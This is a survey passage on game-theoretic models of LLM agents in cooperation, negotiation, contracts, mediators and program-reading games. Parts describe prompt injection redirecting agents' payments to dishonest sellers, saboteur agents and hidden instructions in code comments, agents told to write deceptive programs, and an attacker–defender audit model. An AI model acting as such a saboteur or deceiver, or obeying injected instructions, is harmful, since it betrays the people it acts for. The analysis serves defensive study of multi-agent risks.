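An agent that contributes under one description and withholds under another may prefer the act named in the first description, expect a more cooperative partner, have misread the payoffs, or be imitating how characters in such stories usually behave. The following tests would help distinguish these explanations in the contribute-or-withhold game.

| Explanation | The agent learns that its partner has contributed | The temptation rises from 5 to 50 | The agent has to state the payoffs |
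|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the named act | The gap remains | It stops contributing at a predictable point | Correct |
| Different expectations of the partner | The gap closes | It stops contributing at a predictable point | Correct |
| Misread payoffs | The gap remains | Little or erratic change | Wrong |
| Imitation of familiar text | The gap remains | Little change | Correct |

The label bonus g predicts when A will stop contributing. If A knows that B has contributed, A should contribute as long as 3 + g is more than the temptation, so with g = 4 it should stop once the temptation passes 7. Another test is to multiply every payoff by ten while leaving g at 4. Contributing then earns 30 + 4 = 34 and withholding earns 50, so the same agent should withhold. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scales payoffs this way but uses only neutral labels. Adding loaded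 labels to that design would show whether words have less influence as the stakes rise. Changing only the temptation is the cleaner test, because an agent that sees the points as having no fixed value might not respond to scaling.

Existing results narrow the possible explanations for some models. GPT-3.5's failures in the prisoner's delight suggest that it misread or ignored the payoffs. GPT-4 always cooperated in that game, so it probably understood them. Expectations alone can't explain GPT-4's swing from 0% to 99% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player that cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever it expects. GPT-4 would also have needed a preference for returning a friend's cooperation. In a stag hunt, by contrast, expecting the partner to cooperate is reason enough to cooperate.

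On average, all four models in FAIRGAME also responded to the payoffs, cooperating more when Buscemi and colleagues made the dilemma milder and less when they made it harsher. To find out whether the agents were also recalling what they had read about the game, the researchers retold it as a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and replaced the numbers with consequences such as starvation. Cooperation stayed high, but when asked, the models recognised the story as a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment therefore couldn't separate a cooperative disposition from knowledge of the game.

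Keeping a familiar story but changing its payoffs would be more informative. Suppose that in the stag hunt, hunting alone now fed everyone better than hunting together. An agent that followed the payoffs would hunt alone, while one that recalled the usual version of the game would probably still hunt with the others.

Refusal to exploit a partner, however large the payoff, is harder to interpret. An agent might keep contributing when the temptation payoff rose to 50 because it had a firm rule against exploiting its partner, or because it was imitating a familiar story. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could replace "exploit" with an invented word and explain exactly what the action does to the partner. If the agent then chose the action, that would suggest its earlier refusal had depended on the word rather than on a rule about the action.

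Such tests work only if the two prompts differ in one respect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two versions of a ten-round game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first, the agent can "Cooperate" or "Defect", and in the second it can cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". The prompts also differ in a second respect, because only the first identifies the game as a prisoner's dilemma. If an agent cooperates more in the second version, the moral words may be responsible, or the agent may no longer be following what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma. A third prompt with both the name and the moral words would separate these explanations.

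## Negotiation and the enforcement of deals

Negotiating agents make claims about private facts, such as how long a job will take or what a buyer would pay. A listener can't trust such claims outright if the speaker would gain by exaggerating. Once the agents agree, each may gain by breaking the agreement. If they don't expect to meet again, they can't count on punishing a breach in later rounds, so they need another way to enforce the deal.

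### How much cheap talk can convey

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from free, unverifiable messages when the speaker wants a slightly different outcome from the listener. Suppose agent A grants computing time to agent B, and only B knows how many hours its job needs. The number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while B wants 10 hours more. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants.

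B can't usefully report an exact figure. If A believed it, B would add 10 hours to every report, and if A then subtracted 10, B would add 20. But B can credibly report a rough range. In one equilibrium, B says "small" if the job needs less than 30 hours and "large" otherwise, and A grants 15 or 65 hours, the middle of each range. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, B wants 40, which is 25 hours from either grant, so B doesn't mind which message it sends. B prefers 15 hours for smaller jobs and 65 for larger ones, so it has no reason to lie.

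The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each range must be 4b hours wider than the one below it, where b is B's bias, the number of extra hours it wants. N different messages are therefore possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 100.

| Extra hours B wants | Most messages possible | What they can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Ranges from 2 to 26 hours wide |
| 5 | 3 | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 hours |
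| 10 | 2 | 0–30 or 30–100 hours |
| 25 or more | 1 | Nothing |

Messages therefore become vaguer as interests diverge. If B is a saboteur that wants the grant to be as wrong as possible, A can't gain by listening.

### Signals that are harder to fake

A message can convey more if sending it costs a liar more than an honest agent. Michael Spence made this argument in 1973 about education, which he modelled as a signal that less able workers find more costly to acquire.

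For software agents, the signal could be a deposit. Suppose an honest partner's jobs fail 10% of the time and a saboteur's 40%, as in the earlier test for sabotage. B offers a deposit D, which it loses if its job fails. Access to the project is worth 3 to either type. An honest B expects to lose 0.1D, so it will offer any deposit up to 30. A saboteur expects to lose 0.4D, so it will offer at most 7.5. Only an honest partner will therefore offer a deposit between 7.5 and 30.

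The deposit stops working if the saboteur values access at 12 or more, because any deposit large enough to deter it would also deter an honest partner. A saboteur could protect its deposit by failing less often, but it would then do less damage.

### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Bargaining adds a second piece of private information. Suppose only the seller knows its cost and only the buyer knows how much it values the item. Trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost, but the seller gains by overstating its cost and the buyer by understating its value.

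Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when only the buyer knows the item's value to them and only the seller knows their cost, no procedure can complete exactly the worthwhile trades if both sides take part voluntarily, each acts in its own interest, and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies when value and cost are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure that trade is worthwhile.

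For example, let value v and cost c each be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both sides submit a price at the same time, and if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's demand, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this procedure in which, over the range where trade is possible,

buyer's offer = (2/3)v + 8.3 and seller's demand = (2/3)c + 25.

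A buyer with a value of 70 offers 55, and a seller with a cost of 40 demands 51.7, so they trade at about 53.3. If the buyer's value is 60, it offers only 48.3 and the trade fails, although it would have created a gain of 20. In general, the agents trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. They miss 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only 16% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this example.

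A subsidy could fix the problem. If the buyer paid the seller's stated cost and the seller received the buyer's stated value, neither could improve its own price by lying. A sponsor would have to cover the difference, which averages 16.7 per pair, and the two agents could cheat the sponsor by agreeing on false reports. A fixed price is sometimes enough. For example, if everyone knows that the cost is below 50 and the value is above 50, the agents can always trade at 50.

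Honest agents can fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both, so a failed negotiation is only weak evidence that one side wanted it to fail.

### Early tests of LLM negotiators

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Claude 2 models in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games. In one game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's value was 60, and each knew only its own figure. In theory, any deal should fall between those figures, with 50 as the natural benchmark for equally skilled bargainers. For most pairs of models, the average price was below 50, and GPT-4 as the buyer paid an average of only 41. Some of the low prices arose because GPT-3.5, in 20% of its games, misunderstood its cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get.

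In another game, two agents had up to eight turns to agree on how to split $100. Agents told to fake desperation raised their payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4, although theory predicts that a sensible opponent will ignore pleas that any agent can make without penalty. Agents told to be cunning and insult their opponent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. Their average payoff of about $49 was no better than without the instruction, because more negotiations collapsed.

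When GPT-3.5 proposed an impossible exchange, GPT-4 corrected it but then offered to give away most of its own money. Bianchi and colleagues warn that an adversary could deliberately make such errors to distract a stronger agent. These models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly useful for deciding what to test in newer ones.

### When one party wants no deal

A saboteur in a group negotiation may want every proposal to fail. The harm it can do depends first on the voting rule. Suppose six agents vote on a proposal, and each honest agent independently accepts it with probability 0.9.

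| Votes needed | All six honest | One always votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 53% | 0% |
| Five | 89% | 59% |
| Four | 98% | 92% |

Requiring fewer votes to pass a deal makes it harder to block, but also lets the majority impose a deal that harms one or two members. A saboteur could then support a bad proposal instead of blocking a good one.

In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built a negotiation test for LLM agents that covers cooperative, competitive and malicious parties. A success rate from such a test means little without a baseline like the one above. If five votes were enough for a deal and a single blocker brought the success rate well below 59%, its arguments must have changed other agents' votes. A rate close to 59% would suggest that the blocker's own vote caused the whole drop.

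### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then bargained in ordinary language without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

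Anthropic also ran three versions in which the goods didn't change hands. In two of the four versions, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

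Bargaining theory predicts that the price will be between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay, but not which model will get the better deal. It also predicts that some worthwhile trades will fail. Counting completed deals can't test this, because it doesn't show how many worthwhile trades the agents missed.

People represented by the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, while Opus users rated theirs 4.05. An agent corrupted by an outsider could likewise give away a few dollars on every deal without its owner becoming suspicious.

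Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Feigned desperation did affect GPT-4, but the participants in Anthropic's market were colleagues and the market wasn't designed to be adversarial.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a larger simulated market, with dishonest sellers in some versions. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid for an order. A customer's payoff was the value of the order minus its price, and an order missing anything the customer had asked for was worth nothing. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total payoff. All the models did worse with an ordinary text search.

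When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total payoff fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In theory, extra options should never make a buyer worse off if it can ignore them without effort. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and some chose worse ones.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers, although their figures for GPT-4.1 in one market (60% for the first offer and 13.3% for the third) give a ratio of only 4.5. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first, but the habit would let a saboteur win orders by answering quickly. A platform could prevent this by collecting offers for a fixed time and delivering them together in random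 order.

Some businesses also posted fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Since any seller can make such claims for free, cheap-talk theory predicts that buyers will ignore them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored them. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Cheap-talk theory doesn't cover prompt injection, since it assumes that a message can change a listener's beliefs but not its goals.

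### Binding contracts

An agreement is easiest to enforce if breaking it costs money. In the contribute-or-withhold game, suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that withholds pays the other an amount t. If both withhold, the payments cancel. A's payoffs are now:

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 3 | t |
| **A withholds** | 5 − t | 1 |

If t is above 2, A does best by contributing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The contract therefore removes the dilemma even in a single round.

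The deal requires an enforcer that can see who withheld and collect the payment, but the evidence doesn't have to be perfect. If the enforcer judges each agent correctly 90% of the time, withholding raises an agent's expected payment from 0.1t to 0.9t, so t has to be above 2.5 to deter withholding. Two agents that always contribute still earn 3 each on average, because a mistaken verdict only moves money between them. In the repeated game with a noisy build, by contrast, accidental failures led to punishments that hurt both agents.

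A contract can also protect against a saboteur that wants to lower A's payoff. If the penalty t is at least 3, A receives at least as much when B withholds as when B contributes. This protection fails if the saboteur has no money to pay the penalty, or if it forges the evidence so that A has to pay. Raising t makes forgery more harmful, so large penalties are safe only if the records are hard to forge.

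Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts with the same six models and four games they used to study repetition. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. On the same scale, where 1 is full cooperation, the average payoff was 0.80 with contracts and 0.59 with repetition. In theory, both mechanisms could have supported full cooperation, so the difference reflects how well the agents used them. Payoffs under contracts also varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

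### Mediators that act for the agents

A mediator can enforce cooperation without payments if agents let it choose their actions. Suppose its published rule is to contribute for both agents if both delegate, and to withhold for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are:

| | B delegates | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A contributes** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
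| **A withholds** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than choosing for itself, and it is better if B also delegates. A doesn't need to trust B or know its type, but the mediator has to know who has delegated and control what those agents do. A saboteur could delegate, let the mediator repair the test suite on its behalf, and then break the suite again through an account the mediator doesn't control. It could also attack the mediator and so control every agent that had delegated.

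In larger groups, mediation has the same problem as voting. If the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, a single saboteur can prevent cooperation by refusing to delegate. Requiring fewer agents to delegate avoids this, but lets some agents benefit without contributing.

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, mediators raised the average payoff to 0.70. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but picked at random to "stay unpredictable". When the simulation let more successful models displace the others, the average reached 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. None of the agents was a saboteur, so the experiments don't show how well either mechanism works against one.

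*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) uses "mediator" more broadly, for anyone who changes the incentives of the people designing the agents. In one example, two companies choose models for contract bargaining, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With better models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23.

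Banning the tool changes the equilibrium payoffs to 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company is slightly worse off and so has a reason to evade the ban. To enforce the ban, a platform must therefore be able to see which tools each agent uses.

A mediator can also promise a payment that it expects never to make. In another example, two companies must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first earns 5 and the second earns 3. These payoffs are reversed if both choose the structured format, and each company loses 2 if their choices differ. The mediator promises to pay the first company 6 if it chooses language and the second chooses the structured format. Language is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second does best to choose it too, and the mediator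 pays nothing.

This assumes that the second company wants to earn as much as possible. A saboteur in its place could choose the structured format and lose 2 instead of earning 3. That choice would force the mediator to pay 6 and leave the first company with 4 instead of 5.

### Programs that read each other

Agents can also make a promise credible by showing the code that will carry it out. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a set of programs, one per player, where no player gains by changing only its own.

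Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, contribute. Otherwise, withhold." Both contribute and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program withholds and B earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, with no payments or mediator. But the programs must match exactly, so an extra space in B's code would make both withhold.

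An LLM could make this less fragile by judging what a program does instead of comparing its text. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls LLMs used this way approximate interpreters. Suppose A predicts B's move correctly with probability a and then copies the predicted move. B earns 3a on average by contributing and 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a by withholding, so B should contribute if a is above 5/7, or about 71%.

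Some models already exceed that figure on a related task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. With class names hidden and comments removed, o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

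But people wrote those strategies to play the game, not to fool a reader. A saboteur could search the 12% of programs that the model misreads for one that always looks cooperative but withholds. If it found one, it would earn 5 each time and A would earn nothing.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead their opponents, but didn't earn substantially more than those opponents.

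In theory, program equilibria can be cooperative or uncooperative, and a simulation of competing populations also had mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types each formed a stable population. In a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both the cooperative and deceptive types.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected each other most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, many agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only a record of past actions.

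The experiment also assumes that each player can read the exact program its opponent will run. A saboteur could show one program and run another, unless a trusted platform runs the code. Even with such a platform, the saboteur could hide instructions to an LLM reader in the comments, or submit a harmless-looking program that calls a language model to choose its actions. The other agents could read all of that program's code and still not know how it would act.

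## From the model to a prediction

Reading an agent's code rarely reveals what it will do, so an operator has to forecast its behaviour. To get a forecast from a game, the operator has to put numbers on the payoffs, find the equilibria, choose among them if there are several, and allow for mistakes.

### Payoffs from a written description

The payoffs of a real task are usually described only in words. Sun and colleagues describe systems in which an LLM translates a written description into a formal game that an ordinary solver can handle. One system first works out what each player knows when it has to move, then builds the tree of possible moves.

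Cobben and colleagues did something similar on a large scale for their benchmark. They used GPT-5.1 to screen 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI. It classified 604 as involving strategic choices by several parties and matched each of these to one or more of six standard two-player games. It then wrote a story for each match, with payoffs between −10 and 10. GPT-5.1 also graded the stories, and 1,535 of the 1,816 passed. Two people who read 30 of them without the payoffs agreed on the underlying game in 26.

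These checks show that the words and numbers fit each other, but not that they fit a real conflict. On average, each strategic risk matched three different games, and the choice of game can reverse the forecast. In the earlier stag hunt between two suspicious agents, mutual restraint earned each agent 4, and attacking a partner that refrained earned 3. If attacking that partner earned 5 instead, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. An operator who can't tell which payoff is right needs to compute both forecasts.

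### Computing an equilibrium

*LLM Active Alignment* (2026) explains why the next step, finding a Nash equilibrium, is hard. The problem is PPAD-complete, which means that researchers know of no method that is fast in every case and doubt that one exists. It is even harder with LLM agents, because they have no short list of actions and their payoffs depend on long interactions that take a lot of computation to simulate.

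Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) get around this by building up the game gradually. Lanier and colleagues use the method for contests between an attacker and a defender:

1. Give each player a few policies, which are complete strategies such as trained controllers.
2. Simulate every pairing of policies to fill in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, in which players may randomise.
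4. Train a new policy for each player that does as well as possible against the opponent's current mix, and add it to the table.
5. Repeat until neither new policy does better than the mix it would replace.

For example, suppose an attacker can inject a prompt into agent 1 or agent 2, and the defender can audit only one of them. A successful injection gains the attacker 4 points at agent 1 or 2 points at agent 2, and the defender loses the same amount. Auditing the targeted agent stops the attack. At first, the attacker can only target agent 1 and the defender can only audit agent 1. The attacker's best reply is to target agent 2, so it adds that policy. The defender then adds auditing agent 2. In the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two table, the defender audits agent 1 two thirds of the time and the attacker targets it one third of the time. The attacker gains 4/3 points on average,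 and no further policy helps either player.

The network game that Lanier and colleagues solved this way is much more complex. The attacker can plant an instruction that an LLM agent follows alongside its normal task, or hijack one of the agent's tool calls. Hijacking a tool call does more damage but is easier to detect. Subverted agents can pass the planted instruction on to others. The defender sees only noisy audit results and can reprompt, reset or isolate an agent. The attacker can't see resets, so it must probe to find out which agents it still controls.

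Filling in the table takes most of the computing time. Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating the pairings that matter most and predicting the rest. They prove that a player's possible gain from switching strategy depends only on payoffs against policies the opponent uses. If each side has 21 policies but uses only two in equilibrium, the analyst needs 21 × 2 + 21 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 80 of the 441 payoffs. If each side uses 12, the analyst needs 360. In a test on the network game with 13 payoffs left to measure, their method reached its best result after simulating one of them, while a version that picked payoffs at random needed four.

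The result shows how well a defence works against the simulated attacks. It doesn't predict whether a real LLM will obey an injected instruction, because the simulator labels each agent benign or malicious. Real LLMs may also fail to randomise as an equilibrium requires. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes two studies in which LLMs favoured some moves in rock-paper-scissors instead of playing each a third of the time. An operator who wants unpredictable audits should therefore use ordinary code, not an LLM, to pick the target at random.

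### Choosing among equilibria

The stag hunt has one equilibrium where both agents refrain and another where both attack. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied two rules for choosing between such equilibria. Payoff dominance selects mutual restraint, because each agent earns 4 instead of 2. Risk dominance favors the action that earns more on average if an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to refrain or attack. Refraining then earns 2 and attacking earns 2.5, so this rule selects mutual attack.

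Neither rule fits all LLMs. In Cobben and colleagues' stag hunt stories, Gemini 3 Flash reached the better outcome 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%. Their tests paired each model with itself.

Players may also choose an equilibrium because it stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point. Two agents that only had to pick the same option succeeded 85% of the time when the prompt stated the payoffs, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Success fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Some agents had therefore been coordinating on whichever option came first, and a payoff table doesn't include the order of the options.

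Attempts to steer agents towards one equilibrium can backfire. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Cobben and colleagues found that adding contracts to the game raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%, and adding messages raised it to 26%. When models were told that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, which is a good response only if the other driver hasn't been told the same thing.

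### Allowing for mistakes

An equilibrium forecast treats a tiny payoff advantage as decisive. The logit rule, also called quantal response, instead makes an agent more likely to choose an action the more it pays:

Pr(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The precision λ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best reply. If λ is the inverse of the error of 0.15 that Guo and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in their coalition experiment, it is about 6.7. With two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1, the chance of choosing the better one is

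1 / (1 + exp(−6.7 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.66.

A gap of 0.5 raises this to 97%.

In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent also takes the other's mistakes into account. In the contribute-or-withhold game, withholding earns 1 + q more than contributing when the partner contributes with probability q. Dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equilibrium then satisfies

q = 1 / (1 + exp(6.7(1 + q)/5)),

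which gives q ≈ 0.17. Each agent therefore contributes 17% of the time, although the Nash equilibrium predicts that it never will. The rescaling matters, because the same λ implies far fewer mistakes when the payoffs are larger numbers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always has the higher payoff, so the logit rule predicts cooperation at most half the time at any λ. Seven of Cobben and colleagues' 15 models cooperated more often than that in the prisoner's dilemma stories, which the rule can't explain. Either the payoffs left out part of the models' utility, or the models didn't choose independently of their partners.

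In level-k models, players depart from equilibrium because their reasoning about others is limited. A level-0 player follows a simple non-strategic rule, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game that separates the levels. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. If level 0 asks for 20, level 1 asks for 19 and level 2 for 18. In the stag hunt between suspicious agents, if level 0 tosses a coin, every higher level attacks.

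*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats LLM agents as players that settle on one level at the start, depending mainly on the kind of game, and keep it. Such an agent would make the same mistake every round, whereas logit mistakes vary at random. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) combines the two rules by creating artificial opponents that aim for the level-k action but make logit errors. It rescales the payoffs so that λ means the same thing in every game.

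### Copies that choose alike

All these methods normally assume that agents choose independently, but Anthropic's agents often didn't. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, although they could have chosen almost anything. Two of the 30 drawn at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. In a writing workshop, several agents separately titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic points out that agents with the same model, similar software around it and similar contexts have little to make them differ.

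Correlation between agents' choices can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average forecast. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of sending a large job to a system that can handle ten at once. The expected number of jobs is three, whether or not the choices are correlated. If the agents choose independently, the chance of more than ten jobs is about 1 in 11,000. If all 30 always make the same choice, it is 1 in 10. If they all make the same choice only a third of the time and choose independently otherwise, it is still about 1 in 30.

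Choosing alike helps agents when they need to match and hurts them when they need to differ. Suppose two agents each pick one of two servers at random. With probability b they make the same random choice, and otherwise they choose independently. They match with probability (1 + b)/2 and differ with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 0.35, they succeed 67.5% of the time if they need to match and 32.5% of the time if they need to differ. Agents that always chose independently would succeed half the time in either case.

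*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found much the same pattern when copies of a model, knowing they were copies, played a single round without communicating. Several models did better than the Nash equilibrium in most kinds of two-player game. Open-weight models did worse in games where the players had to choose differently. Coordination was also much less reliable in larger teams, so agents that know they are copies may still fail to make the same choice.

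### One provider, many players

Copies that choose separately may still each try to exploit the others. In Shaki and colleagues' example, by contrast, a provider that advises 90% of the players cares about its clients' total payoff. Mutual cooperation costs each player 2, mutual defection costs each 4, and a player that cooperates with a defector loses 5 while the defector loses nothing. If everyone chose independently, all would defect and lose 4. The provider instead tells its clients to cooperate, and they lose an average of

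0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3.

The other provider's clients defect and lose only 0.4 on average.

This changes the forecast only if a provider advises more than one side of the same interaction. If one company's model advises only buyers and another's advises only sellers, Shaki and colleagues prove that the outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. Size isn't always a disadvantage, since the larger provider's clients do better in a game that rewards players for siding with the majority. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that clients follow their provider's instructions.

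### Signals of similarity

An agent may also cooperate because it believes its partner will make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) models this belief with a similarity score b. An agent considering a change of strategy expects its partner to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this gives the Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 exact copies choose whatever is best for all of them.

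Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both agents cooperate, each earns 2. An agent that switches to defecting expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is less than 2 when b is above one half. If both defect, each earns 1, and switching to cooperation is worth 2b, which is again better when b is above one half. Similarity above 50% therefore changes the prediction from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The argument is controversial, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, defecting is still the better choice.

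Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in this kind of game. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores. The models mostly justified cooperation as the way to maximise their own payoff, which fits the theory better than an appeal to generosity would.

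However, a similarity score can change an agent's choice even when it is no evidence that its partner will choose the same way. In a second test on five of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses. A saboteur could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting. Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately how similar the agents think they are and how often their choices match.

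### How the forecasts have fared

Cobben and colleagues' results allow a comparison with the standard equilibria. The table shows how often the 15 models achieved the highest total payoff.

| Game | Equilibria without randomising | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 47% |
| Chicken | One gives way | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | Both choose the same option | 47% |
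| Stag hunt | Both cooperate or both play safe | 57% |
| Coordination | Both choose the same option | 80% |
| No conflict | Both choose the best option | 100% |

The overall figure was 61%. The Nash prediction failed badly in the prisoner's dilemma stories but worked well for bare payoff tables, where models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time. Adding payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect, making equilibrium play 7.7 percentage points more common in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken combined.

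The models were much more predictable from their own past choices. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of them five times on a sample of stories, 92% of the answers matched the model's most common answer to the same story. A forecaster who knows which model is playing can therefore predict far more accurately than one who knows only the game, at least until the developer updates the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) supports this conclusion. It tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they had become alike in competitive play but still differed in how much they cooperated.

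In most tests, researchers explain choices they have already seen. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents tended to cooperate instead of reaching the Nash equilibrium when sharing a network and when choosing how much to produce for a market. The paper then proposed a model of the agents' reasoning that accounts for this. A harder test is to fit a model on some games and use it to predict agents' choices in others.

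Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, ran such a test on the effects of training. Fine-tuning an LLM on one game can make it better or worse at another, and they tried to predict which would happen. They compared two ways of summarising a game as a list of numbers, one based on its payoffs and the other on the behaviour it calls for. The behavioural summaries predicted changes in performance on held-out games. Predictions from existing payoff-based summaries relied mostly on memorising the games already seen and failed on new ones. An LLM's results on one game may therefore poorly predict its results on another, even if the two have similar payoff tables.

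*General Social Agents* (2025) sets out a stricter procedure for predicting choices. It fits level-k-based AI agents to people's choices in Arad and Rubinstein's game, checks them on variants of that game, and then uses them to predict how new participants will play games that nobody has played. The AI agents serve only to predict human choices, but researchers could use the same three stages to predict how LLM agents will play.

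### Poor predictions and useful warnings

Game theory mispredicts LLM agents in other games besides the prisoner's dilemma. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from recent studies that LLMs are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. The theory therefore underestimates cooperation in the first kind of game and overestimates coordination in the second, so no single correction, such as a bonus for cooperating, would fix it. However, most of those studies used models without extra reasoning or tools, and the book adds that newer reasoning models complicate this conclusion.

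Agents may approach equilibrium as they gain experience. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict their partners' next moves and respond well eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. But this could take longer than a deployment lasts. The folk theorem also implies that agents that look further ahead could settle on any of a wide range of outcomes.

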